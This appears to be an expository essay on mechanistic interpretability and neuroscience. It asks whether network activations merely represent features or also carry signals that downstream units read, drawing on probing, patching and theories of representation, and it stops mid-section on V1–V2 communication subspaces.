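# Do neural activations carry information to downstream units as well as represent features?

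## Activations, features and the units that read them

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from earlier units by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. "Activation" can also mean the whole vector of these numbers at one place in the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, describe activations in two ways. An activation can represent a property of the input, called a feature. It can also be a signal that downstream units, the ones whose input depends on it, use in their own computations. Researchers disagree about whether a good enough account of what activations represent makes it unnecessary to describe how downstream units use them.

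In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the same vector can be described as representing a feature and as carrying information to later components. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran 100,000 sentences of this pattern and found that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They found that some components detect that "John" has occurred before and add a vector that records the repetition. Components a few layers later read that vector, and their output steers the name-copying components away from "John". In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) could change which name a copying component avoided by adding the vector at the position of one name or the other, or by removing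 it. The vector can therefore be described as representing "this name has already appeared" or, equally well, as a signal that makes a later component avoid a name.

Researchers disagree about what a complete description needs, though none of them deny that activations have effects. One view is that a list of features is enough. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay written against that view, takes it to mean that any mechanism breaks down usefully into directions in activation space, each with a specific function in the model. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* warns that the usual way of finding such directions, which is to decompose the activations at one place in isolation, may recover features that explain the statistics of those activations but miss the ones the model's computations use. Other researchers start from the connections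 between components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses only a model's weights, and no features, to score each possible pair of components by how far the second is set up to read what the first writes.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, called its embedding. Each layer then adds to that vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this total is a vector of 768 numbers that passes through 12 layers, each with an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

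Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream at one position as a sum. With their notation slightly shortened, it reads

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ add. The stream after layer $\ell$ is the embedding plus everything added up to that point. Each $a_k$ is itself a sum of one vector from each attention head in the layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so the final stream at each position is a sum of 157 vectors (one embedding, 144 from heads and 12 from MLPs, ignoring a few constants).

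The terms "writing" and "reading" go back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A component writes by adding a vector to the stream. It reads by applying a matrix of weights to the stream, which picks out some directions and drops others. Elhage and colleagues thought of the whole stream as one big communication channel, because it computes nothing itself and all layers exchange information through it. Merullo and colleagues use "communication channel" in a narrower and more useful sense, for a subspace (a set of directions far smaller than the whole) that one particular component writes to and another reads from. The signal is what a component actually writes to such a channel on a given input.

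The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. Analysts usually drop this step because on any fixed input most of it folds into the neighbouring weights. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, raises a more serious objection. If an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 5, the stream at layer 10 does not simply move by $v$, because the components in between are nonlinear and may write something quite different when their input changes. The sum therefore reliably records which component wrote what on one particular run, but an experiment is needed to find out what would have followed from a different write.

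Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token position to another. A head applies three matrices to the stream. The first produces a query at the position doing the reading, and the second produces a key at each position it might read from. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each pair of positions, and a normalising step turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to one for each reading position $i$. The third matrix, $W_V$, produces a value at each position $j$, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts the weighted mix of values back into a vector the size of the stream. What the head writes at position $i$ is

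$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j$$

Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values and outputs determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. This matters in the Mary and John case because the signal about the repeated name affects the copying head's query, so it changes where that head attends but not how it copies what is there.

In GPT-2 small, each head's value matrix turns the stream's 768 numbers into 64, so it can respond to at most 64 independent directions of the stream. The remaining 704 or more form its null space, and anything written there has no effect on that head's values, though it may still affect the head's queries and keys, which have their own null spaces. Two components can therefore write to the same stream at the same position and be read by entirely different heads. Elhage and colleagues add that a vector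 stays in the stream until some component cancels it. They saw hints of such cancellation in MLP units and heads that seem to read a direction and write back its negative.

An MLP works on one position at a time. Its formula is

$$m = W_2\, \sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately, for instance by setting negative numbers to zero. The hidden units in the middle are the MLP's neurons. Each row of $W_1$ is the direction that one neuron reads, and the matching column of $W_2$ is the direction in which it writes. Barez and colleagues describe MLPs as the place where models often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention does the routing. The idea of a null space applies less well here. A single neuron ignores almost everything in the stream, but there are typically four times as many neurons in an MLP as the stream has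 dimensions, and *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the point that when the weights between them cover every direction, the MLP as a whole ignores nothing.

The same ratio makes the stream crowded. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer model. At its midpoint, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and their outputs have to pass through the stream to reach an equal number of neurons above.

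### Features and superposition

On the usual account, the stream contains features, though the term has no settled definition. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers several. A feature might be a property of the input that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction, such as the presence of a car. This definition automatically excludes anything humans would not recognise. A feature might instead be any function of the input, but then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a representation breaks down, and admits that this is fuzzier. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, similarly require that a feature cannot be split into simpler independent factors.

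Barez and colleagues define features more strictly, as structures in activation space that both predict a concept and are causally relevant to it, so that strengthening or suppressing one changes the model's behaviour accordingly. A catalogue of such features would include some facts about how the model uses them, which makes the two sides of the dispute harder to separate than the slogans suggest. However, it would not identify which component reads each feature.

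In its common and simplest form, a feature is a variable that the activation vector encodes along a fixed direction, the feature direction. If $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the current input, then the activation is roughly a weighted sum:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The dot product of $h$ with a feature's direction estimates the feature's strength. Barez and colleagues regard this linear description as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Known counterexamples include features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

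The number of features in the sum can exceed the number of dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode many more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. A single neuron will therefore often respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

A toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe shows how this can work at all. It squeezes five features $x$ into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

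$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Suppose the five feature directions are arrows of length one, evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the dot products with the five directions are 1 for the feature itself, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias $b$ of −0.31 and applying ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69. When two features that are not neighbours are active, their arrows partly cancel. Each has a dot product of only 0.19, which becomes zero after the bias and ReLU, but the direction between them has a dot product of 0.62 and stays positive. The output then shows one feature that was absent and neither of the two that were present. Five features therefore fit into two dimensions only if they rarely occur together, which is why the hypothesis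 is paired with an assumption that features are sparse.

Superposition is well supported in toy models but remains a hypothesis in large language models. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are common in these larger models, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can arise even when a network has room for all its features.

### Tools for finding features and testing their effects

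If features outnumber neurons, one cannot find them by inspecting neurons. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that analysts train on activations from one place in the model. It learns a large dictionary of directions, several times more than the space has dimensions, and rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum $\hat{h}$ of a few of them with strengths $z$. In its basic form the training minimises

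$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the directions used, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Analysts then usually label each direction by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. Both steps focus on what caused the activation, and the loss has no term for what later layers do with $h$.

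A probe is a simpler tool for cases where the analyst already knows which property to look for. It is a classifier, often a linear one, that learns from labelled examples to predict from the activation whether, say, a word is a noun or a sentence is positive in tone. If it succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable, meaning that an outside observer can recover it, though the network itself may never do so. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

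Testing whether a network uses an activation requires changing it. In ablation, the experimenter removes an activation or replaces it with a neutral value, then measures the effect on the output. The choice of neutral value affects the results. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later units rely on the average value as a built-in constant. They instead used an average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, which erased the information about which name was repeated and kept the rest. If performance falls, the network was relying on what the ablation removed, but stable performance shows little because another component may be doing the same job.

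Patching replaces the activation with the one from a different input. An experimenter might run the model on a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, save one activation, and insert it into a run on the sentence about John. If $M$ is some measure of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for the two names, the effect of the patch is

$$M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run})$$

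Ordinary activation patching changes an activation for every component that reads it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of GPT-2 small, changes it only along chosen paths, so one component can receive the substitute while the others still receive the original. It can therefore attribute an effect to a specific pair of components, one that writes the activation and one that reads it. Neither a probe nor a sparse autoencoder does this by itself.

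Researchers say that an activation "represents" something based on any of these results, from a successful probe to a successful patch. This usage mixes different senses of the word, which Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Use and usability*.

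## Carrying information, being usable and being used

A network that passes on just two numbers is enough to show how these senses differ. Suppose it receives two independent variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one of its layers turns them into the activation

$$h = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

Reader A, a downstream unit with weights (1/2, 1/2), adds half of the first number to half of the second, so it receives exactly $x_1$. Reader B, with weights (1/2, −1/2), receives exactly $x_2$. When $x_1$ is 3 and $x_2$ is 1, $h$ is (4, 2), so reader A receives 3 and reader B receives 1.

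Deleting reader B leaves $h$ unchanged, so anyone who records $h$ can still decode $x_2$ without error, but nothing in the network now reads $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 5 changes $h$ to (8, −2), but reader A still receives 3 because the change lies entirely in reader A's null space.

Whether $h$ still represents $x_2$ depends on what "represent" means. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, distinguishes the vehicle of a representation (the internal state that does the representing) from its content (what the state represents). Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. In the example, $h$ is one vehicle with two candidate contents, and deleting reader B affects only one of them. An experiment showing that $h$ as a whole matters to the output would therefore not settle whether $h$ still represents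 $x_2$.

### Three levels

Baker and colleagues sort researchers' uses of the word "representation" into three levels. They do not rank the levels, which they think suit different kinds of research.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. Here $h$ represents $x_1$, $x_2$, their sum and whatever else correlates with them. This definition lets computer scientists compare the mathematical properties of different layers without first agreeing on what a real representation is. It is also very permissive, since it implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement and, because dependence runs both ways, that causes represent their effects. Level 1 also doesn't allow a representation to be wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of an object, even though their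 visual system carries as much information about its location as before.

Level 2 requires the information to be useful for some goal, in a format that a plausible decoder could use, or both. Information can meet one condition without the other. Signals leaving the retina contain the identity of an object, which is useful, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing. A rat in a maze might encode the texture of the walls in an easily readable form but have no use for it. The usual test of format is whether a linear decoder can extract the information, and $x_2$ passes with or without reader B.

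Once researchers assign a brain region a goal, they can also say that it makes mistakes. If its job is to detect faces, it makes a mistake when it responds to an electrical outlet, whereas at Level 1 it simply represents "face or outlet". Level 2 yields what Baker and colleagues call "how possibly" explanations, which describe how a system could perform a task. The results depend on which task and decoder the researcher chose, and the state being studied may have no effect on anything.

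Level 3 requires an actual downstream effect. In the network with one reader, $h$ represents $x_1$ at this level but not $x_2$. Evidence of such an effect supports claims about how a system works, but it is hard to get and often doesn't settle what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that an area of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey, but they still debate whether its activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Level 3 also excludes states that have no effect yet. For example, a person who memorises a foreign phrase by its sound has stored something that will guide their behaviour only once they learn the language.

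At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some said they thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was informal, but it fits a common pattern in interpretability, where researchers have in mind that a network uses the information but report only that a probe can decode it.

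### What Shannon information leaves out

Shannon's mutual information, $I(h; x_2)$, measures level 1 precisely. It is the average amount by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $x_2$. It depends only on the joint distribution of $h$ and $x_2$, so deleting reader B leaves it unchanged.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes the problem worse. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

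Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before it, so information about any property of the input cannot increase from layer to layer. (In a transformer this applies to all token positions taken together, since attention can bring a single position information from the others.) By this measure, the raw pixels of a photograph represent "cat" at least as well as any later layer does. An invertible layer preserves the information exactly. The layer that produces $h$ is invertible, so $h$, the original inputs and any rotation of $h$ all carry equal information about $x_2$. Shannon information therefore cannot explain why a network processes its input at all, or which results later units use.

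Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a repair that takes the observer's limits into account. They begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors. Each predictor $f$ turns an observation of $X$ into a probability distribution over $Y$ and pays a penalty when it gives the true value a low probability. The lowest average penalty that any allowed predictor can reach is

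$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

Usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers this penalty, compared with seeing nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this measure equals Shannon information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of error, the measure equals the variance in $Y$ that the best regression explains ($R^2$ times the variance of $Y$). *Conditional probing* (2021) applies the measure to network activations, with a family of probes as $\mathcal{V}$.

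Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information about its subject as the plain text because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A program that reads English, however, can use the decrypted message but gets almost nothing from the encrypted one. They describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) seems to describe it better, saying that processing adds no new information but makes existing information easier to use.

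The same thing can happen to $h$. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and we want to know their product. When the product is 1, $h$ is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), and when it is −1, $h$ is (0, 2) or (0, −2). So $h$ determines the product, yet a linear regression on $h$ explains none of the product's variance. If the next layer takes the absolute value of each number, only (2, 0) and (0, 2) remain, and subtracting the second number from the first gives twice the product. That layer adds no Shannon information, but it raises the linearly usable information about the product from zero to its maximum.

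Usable information is a good measure of Level 2, but not of Level 3. With linear predictors as $\mathcal{V}$, $h$ has full usable information about $x_2$ even after reader B is removed. If $\mathcal{V}$ were restricted to predictors that take only what reader A receives as input, usable information about $x_2$ would be zero. This is the right answer, but getting it requires knowing reader A's weights. The method would also fail if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated in the data, because reader A's input would then help to predict $x_2$, even though changing $x_2$'s contribution to $h$ would still not affect reader A.

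A linear decoder is a fair model of the actual downstream computation only at a language model's last layer, where all that remains is one known matrix that converts the activation into scores for the next token. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses an influential theory that connects measuring a concept with a linear probe to changing it by adding a vector, and points out that the theory's guarantees cover only this layer. In earlier layers, many downstream components use the activation, most of them nonlinearly, and the theory does not apply.

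### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, had already proposed a set of tests for something close to Level 3. On Harding's account, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they can misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

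The test for information is a successful probe. Strictly speaking, information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across inputs. A single vector such as (4, 2) gives no information about $x_2$ without a way to decode it, and the decoding method comes from how $h$ varies across inputs.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, an experimenter reduces that information, leaves information about other properties alone and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the intervention to weaken every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers, such as every small linear one. The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". Removing information about whether the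 subject is singular should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance might fall, but it would evidently still be using the information that the subject is singular.

In the two-reader network, a suitable intervention replaces both numbers in $h$ with their average, so (4, 2) becomes (3, 3). A probe for $x_2$ now gives 0, while a probe for $x_1$ still gives 3. Reader B, if present, loses its input, while reader A's input does not change. If the output depends on what reader B receives, $h$ passes the test of use for $x_2$ only when reader B is present.

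The test for misrepresentation instead corrects an activation and checks whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If pushing the activation towards "noun" makes the model more likely to accept the sentence, this supports the suspicion. In the two-reader network, setting $h$ to (8, −2) when $x_2$ is really 1 gives reader B the value 5, which is wrong. With only reader A present, the same setting causes no error, so correcting it improves nothing. By this test, a system can misrepresent only information that it uses.

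Later writers have mostly disputed the misrepresentation criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant but keeps criteria similar to the other two. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep all three criteria. They describe representations as effects of features in the input and causes of the model's behaviour, and say that an experimenter can patch them to mislead the model.

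*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the criteria to whole algorithms. Its example is a small circuit that compares two shapes and two faces. One intermediate variable records whether the shapes match, another records whether the faces match, and the output is positive if these two variables agree. The face variable satisfies all three criteria. It correlates with whether the faces match, the output depends on it, and forcing it to "different" when the faces are the same produces a wrong answer. A neural network inherits these contents if it implements the circuit, meaning that under some mapping between the two, interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the circuit. For trained networks, the mapping usually has to start with a rotation of the activation space, because the variables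 do not line up with single units, just as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do not line up with the two numbers in $h$.

A 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues, discussed by Geiger and colleagues, implies that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Similarly, a network that gets one input wrong can be described as an imperfect implementation of the intended algorithm or as a perfect implementation of a different algorithm that includes the mistake. Calling the mistake a misrepresentation requires preferring the first description, perhaps because it is simpler. Geiger and colleagues conclude that causal role alone is not enough if the aim is to predict what a network will do on new inputs. A claim that a network uses $x_2$ thus depends partly on a choice of variables, which must be justified separately.

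### Decodable variables that networks did not use

Trained networks do contain variables in the position of $x_2$. The closest match is in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studied object counting in vision transformers, models that treat small regions of an image as tokens. In the final layer, probes could accurately recover the count from the tokens that showed objects, but patching those tokens did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. A natural explanation is that the information had moved elsewhere by the final layer, leaving behind a copy that the model did not use.

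*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for very small models that process nested brackets, with two layers and one attention head per layer. Probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the subspace the probe used had almost no effect. The models depended instead on attention to the most recent bracket still open, and blocking that single connection made performance collapse. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines a different architecture, which solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Many task variables were linearly decodable from these states, yet ablating them did about as much damage as the random controls. Replacing a whole state did far more damage, so the states mattered, but not mainly through the directions the probes had found.

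As with any ablation, a missing effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information, since the network may hold the same information in a second form that the probe missed. The intervention may also not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) pushed activations along a probe's direction while a model reasoned in writing. As a check, it also applied the push at the point where the model gives its answer, and this changed none of 400 answers. The paper therefore declared the whole test uninterpretable rather than concluding that the model ignored the variable. An exploratory follow-up replaced the entire activation with one from elsewhere. The model's next mention of a candidate answer then matched the replacement in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position.

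Decodability is also some evidence of use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a language model that judged statements true or false. The experimenters used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by their importance to a truth probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's output. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. A feature that ranked high only for the probe was therefore much less likely to affect the answers than one that ranked high on both lists, but more likely to affect them than a random feature.

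*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for moving from results like these to claims about mechanisms. One principle is to separate the information an activation represents from the information the computation uses, and the paper also cites evidence from human vision for this distinction. Another is to separate causal relevance from causal role, because an intervention can show that an activation matters without showing what it does.

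Reader C, a third unit in the toy network, illustrates the second distinction. Its weights are (1, 0), so it receives $x_1 + x_2$. It is more accurate to say that the network uses this sum than that it uses $x_2$, although a researcher who only ablated $x_2$ would see reader C's input change and conclude that the network uses $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by one and lowering $x_2$ by one leaves reader C unaffected, whereas a unit that relied on $x_2$ itself would respond. Hu and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, in which researchers first state what operation they think a component performs and then work out which downstream quantities should change and which should not.

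### Does representing a property mean passing it on?

If activations represent things only when the network uses them, it may seem unnecessary to say separately that they carry information to downstream units. The argument runs as follows:

1. An activation represents a property only if the network uses the information that the activation carries about it.
2. A network uses that information only if the input of some later unit depends on it.
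3. So whenever an activation represents a property, it passes something about that property to a downstream unit.

If correlation is enough for representation, or if being usable is enough, the conclusion is false, and the network without reader B is a counterexample. The conclusion therefore depends on whether representation requires use.

Philosophers have long argued that carrying information about something is not enough to represent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the informational view, on which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. This view makes probes directly relevant to what a network represents. Its main difficulty is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. If faces usually cause a state and electrical outlets sometimes do, correlation gives no reason to say that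 the state means "face" and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it means "face or outlet" and is always right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that a causal theory of content has to consider the function a representation serves within a larger system. The philosopher Nicholas Shea likewise explains representation in terms of internal states that correlate with or correspond to the world and interact in processes that serve a task.

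If a state must be used to count as a representation, it can become one without itself changing. Engineers often freeze a trained network's weights and attach new units for a new task. If they attached reader B to the one-reader network in this way, $h$ would stay exactly the same but, on this view, begin to represent $x_2$. That can seem odd, and it can make it seem wrong to deny that the unused state was already a representation. But many ordinary properties also depend on things elsewhere. For example, an unchanged string of characters becomes a password when a system is set to accept it.

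Memories that are never acted on, such as a phone number someone remembers but never dials, are a harder case. Baker and colleagues would count an effect on a memory system as use, even if no behaviour follows. One could also weaken the requirement, so that some later unit need only be disposed to respond in suitable circumstances. That would include the phone number and still exclude $x_2$, since no input would make the one-reader network respond to it. It would also exclude the phrase that someone has memorised in a language they cannot yet speak, unless one counted responses that further learning might produce. But further training could also give the one-reader network a reader B, so $x_2$ would then count too, and the requirement would be no stronger than usability.

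This part of the disagreement looks largely verbal. Two people can disagree about whether $h$ represents $x_2$ when reader B is absent, yet agree on every weight, every activation and the result of every intervention. Machine learning researchers who call any internal state a representation are not mistaken, but the word does not imply that anything reads the state.

The step from information being used to a later unit receiving it needs less defence, but it depends on who the user is. Baker and colleagues allow for users outside the system, such as a scientist. A developer who decodes $x_2$ with a probe and acts on the result is using the information, even though no unit in the network receives it. The argument must therefore be limited to use by the network itself. It must also count the network's output as downstream and, in a recurrent network, the same unit at a later time step. The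 step is then close to true by definition, because an activation can affect the output only through whatever comes after it.

Together, the two premises establish only that some unit receives some information about the property. Two networks might both use $x_1$ and $x_2$, but in different ways. In one, readers A and B both feed directly into the output. In the other, an attention head copies the content that reader A receives, and what reader B receives determines where the head attends. A list of the features in $h$ that the network uses would be the same for both, although changing $x_2$ would have quite different effects in each.

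## Brain activity that other areas do and do not read

Neuroscientists faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. They can often tell what an animal is looking at from a recording of its brain, without knowing which other cells, if any, respond to the recorded activity. They usually call such activity a neural code, and the dispute over that phrase is mostly about whether the decoder is supposed to be the researcher or other parts of the brain.

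### The dispute over neural codes

Researchers typically show an animal bars at different angles and record from a neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing. If the neuron fires fastest when the bar is vertical, they say that it codes for orientation. The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticized this way of speaking in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). In *Neural coding* (2019), a reply to commentators, Brette accepts that "the neuron encodes orientation" can be a literal report of a correlation. The meaning changes when researchers then say that the brain decodes or reads the orientation.

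The experimenter decodes a firing rate by looking it up on a curve, which they measured by choosing the angles and controlling everything else in the picture. The animal has no such curve. Contrast also affects the firing rate, so the same number of spikes could come from many different pictures. Brette, in *On the notion of information in neuroscience*, compares the neuron to a thermometer without a scale. The height of the liquid carries as much Shannon information about temperature as a reading in degrees would, but it is nearly useless to someone who doesn't know how height relates to temperature. Brette prefers to describe a spike as an action that one neuron performs on others.

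Most commentators agreed that researchers often misuse the coding metaphor, but several defended it. Schultz and Gava defined a neural code as the rules by which events in the world map onto neural activity. By the same reasoning, heart cells would encode running speed, because they fire faster when an animal runs, but hardly anyone wants to say that. Schultz and Gava replied that this would not be a reasonable coding analysis, because it picks the wrong variables. Brette answered that they need to define what makes an analysis reasonable.

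Gallistel defended information theory by treating perception as communication between the world and the brain. On this account, colour vision captures much of the information in the light that surfaces reflect. An animal that steers by the sun has to subtract the sun's current direction from its intended course, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette agrees that it makes sense to ask how much information gets through the optic nerve, which is a bottleneck where signals flow mostly one way. But species that live in the same surroundings have different colour vision, which the statistics of those surroundings cannot explain alone. Gallistel also infers that neurons must carry out the subtraction because it would solve the animal's navigation problem.

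De Wit and colleagues proposed asking what the brain itself might be able to decode, as a compromise. Brette rejects this too, arguing that the brain doesn't convert its activity back into angles of bars and that a code needs an interpreter who already knows what it stands for. This objection seems weaker than the others. In the two-number network described earlier, reader A received $x_1$ without any information about what it stood for. If "decoding" means only that a later cell's input depends on one variable and not on another, it needs no interpreter, and experimenters can test for it. Brette's own description of spikes as actions requires the same test. His criticism still holds in one respect, which is that a correlation with the stimulus doesn't test whether a later cell's input depends on the variable.

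One group of commentators from artificial intelligence, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019), argued in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* that coding is an insufficient guide to building a system that learns to pursue goals in a changing world. They thought the richest insights had come from studying control, optimisation and learning. Their claim is about how to build a network, though, and someone trying to explain a finished one may still need to know what its activations encode.

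### What an animal has to go on

Eliasmith had already described the gap between experimenter and organism in terms of probabilities. Eliasmith (2005), in *A new perspective on representational problems*, contrasts the observer's perspective with the animal's. The observer chooses a stimulus $s$, records the response $r$ and estimates $p(r \mid s)$, the probability of that response given the stimulus. The animal has the response and must infer the stimulus, so what matters to it is $p(s \mid r)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

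$$p(s \mid r) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\, p(s)}{p(r)}$$

Suppose a cell in a frog's eye fires on 90% of occasions when a fly is in view and on 10% of other occasions. If an experimenter shows a fly on half the trials, there is a 90% chance that a fly is in view when the cell fires. At a pond where a fly is in view only 1% of the time, that chance is about 8%, even though the cell responds in the same way.

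The observer can also see the fly, as well as the frog's neurons. In 1958 work that Eliasmith cites, Fitzhugh instead tried to infer an unknown stimulus from a nerve fibre's response alone, and used independent knowledge of the stimulus only afterwards, to check the answer.

Eliasmith defines a perspective as the information available to a processor from a transmitter, so a single neuron or brain area can have one, and no conscious viewer is required. This definition suits the question about activations because a downstream unit has only the information that reaches it. Eliasmith bases the content of a representation on statistical dependence, but what an area could infer from its input may differ from what it does with that input.

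Nicholas Shea's theory of representation makes that further step part of what gives a state its content. Any pattern of activity correlates with many things, but on Shea's view, the correlations that matter are those that help explain how later processes accomplish the system's task by responding to the pattern. The same pattern could therefore have different contents in two animals whose later processes used it differently. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) cite Shea when they interpret activity patterns as having the function of conveying information about the world.

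Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, give an example of why correlation is not enough for representation. Many animals flee when a dark shape expands in their field of view. Their neural activity corresponds closely to the expanding shape, but they flee because of danger, and patterns of light are not dangerous. Baker, Lansdell and Kording therefore require a representation to help cause behaviour as well as to correspond to something. They also want evidence that the behaviour fails without it. This is stricter than Harding's test of use, because a network with a backup copy of the information could pass Harding's test and fail this one.

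### The communication subspace

João Semedo and colleagues (2019) measured which activity in V1 was related to activity in V2, a neighbouring visual area. The Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019) explains that anatomical work had already shown the two areas to be highly connected. The team simultaneously recorded 88 to 159 neurons in V1 and 24 to 37 in V2 in three anaesthetised macaques, while a screen showed drifting stripes at eight orientations, 400 times each. They then subtracted each neuron's average response to each orientation and analysed the remaining fluctuations, because the stripes could not explain why V1 and V2 fluctuated together while the picture stayed the same.

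They then predicted the V2 fluctuations $Y$ from the V1 fluctuations $X$ with a linear model:

$$Y = XB, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(B) = m$$

An unrestricted regression from V1 to V2 activity can give each V2 neuron its own weighting of the V1 neurons. Setting the rank to $m$ makes all the V2 neurons draw on the same $m$ weighted sums. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) calls this the most popular way to estimate such shared channels. If a small $m$ predicts V2 as well as the unrestricted model does, the other directions of V1 activity add nothing to the prediction and are an estimate of V2's null space.

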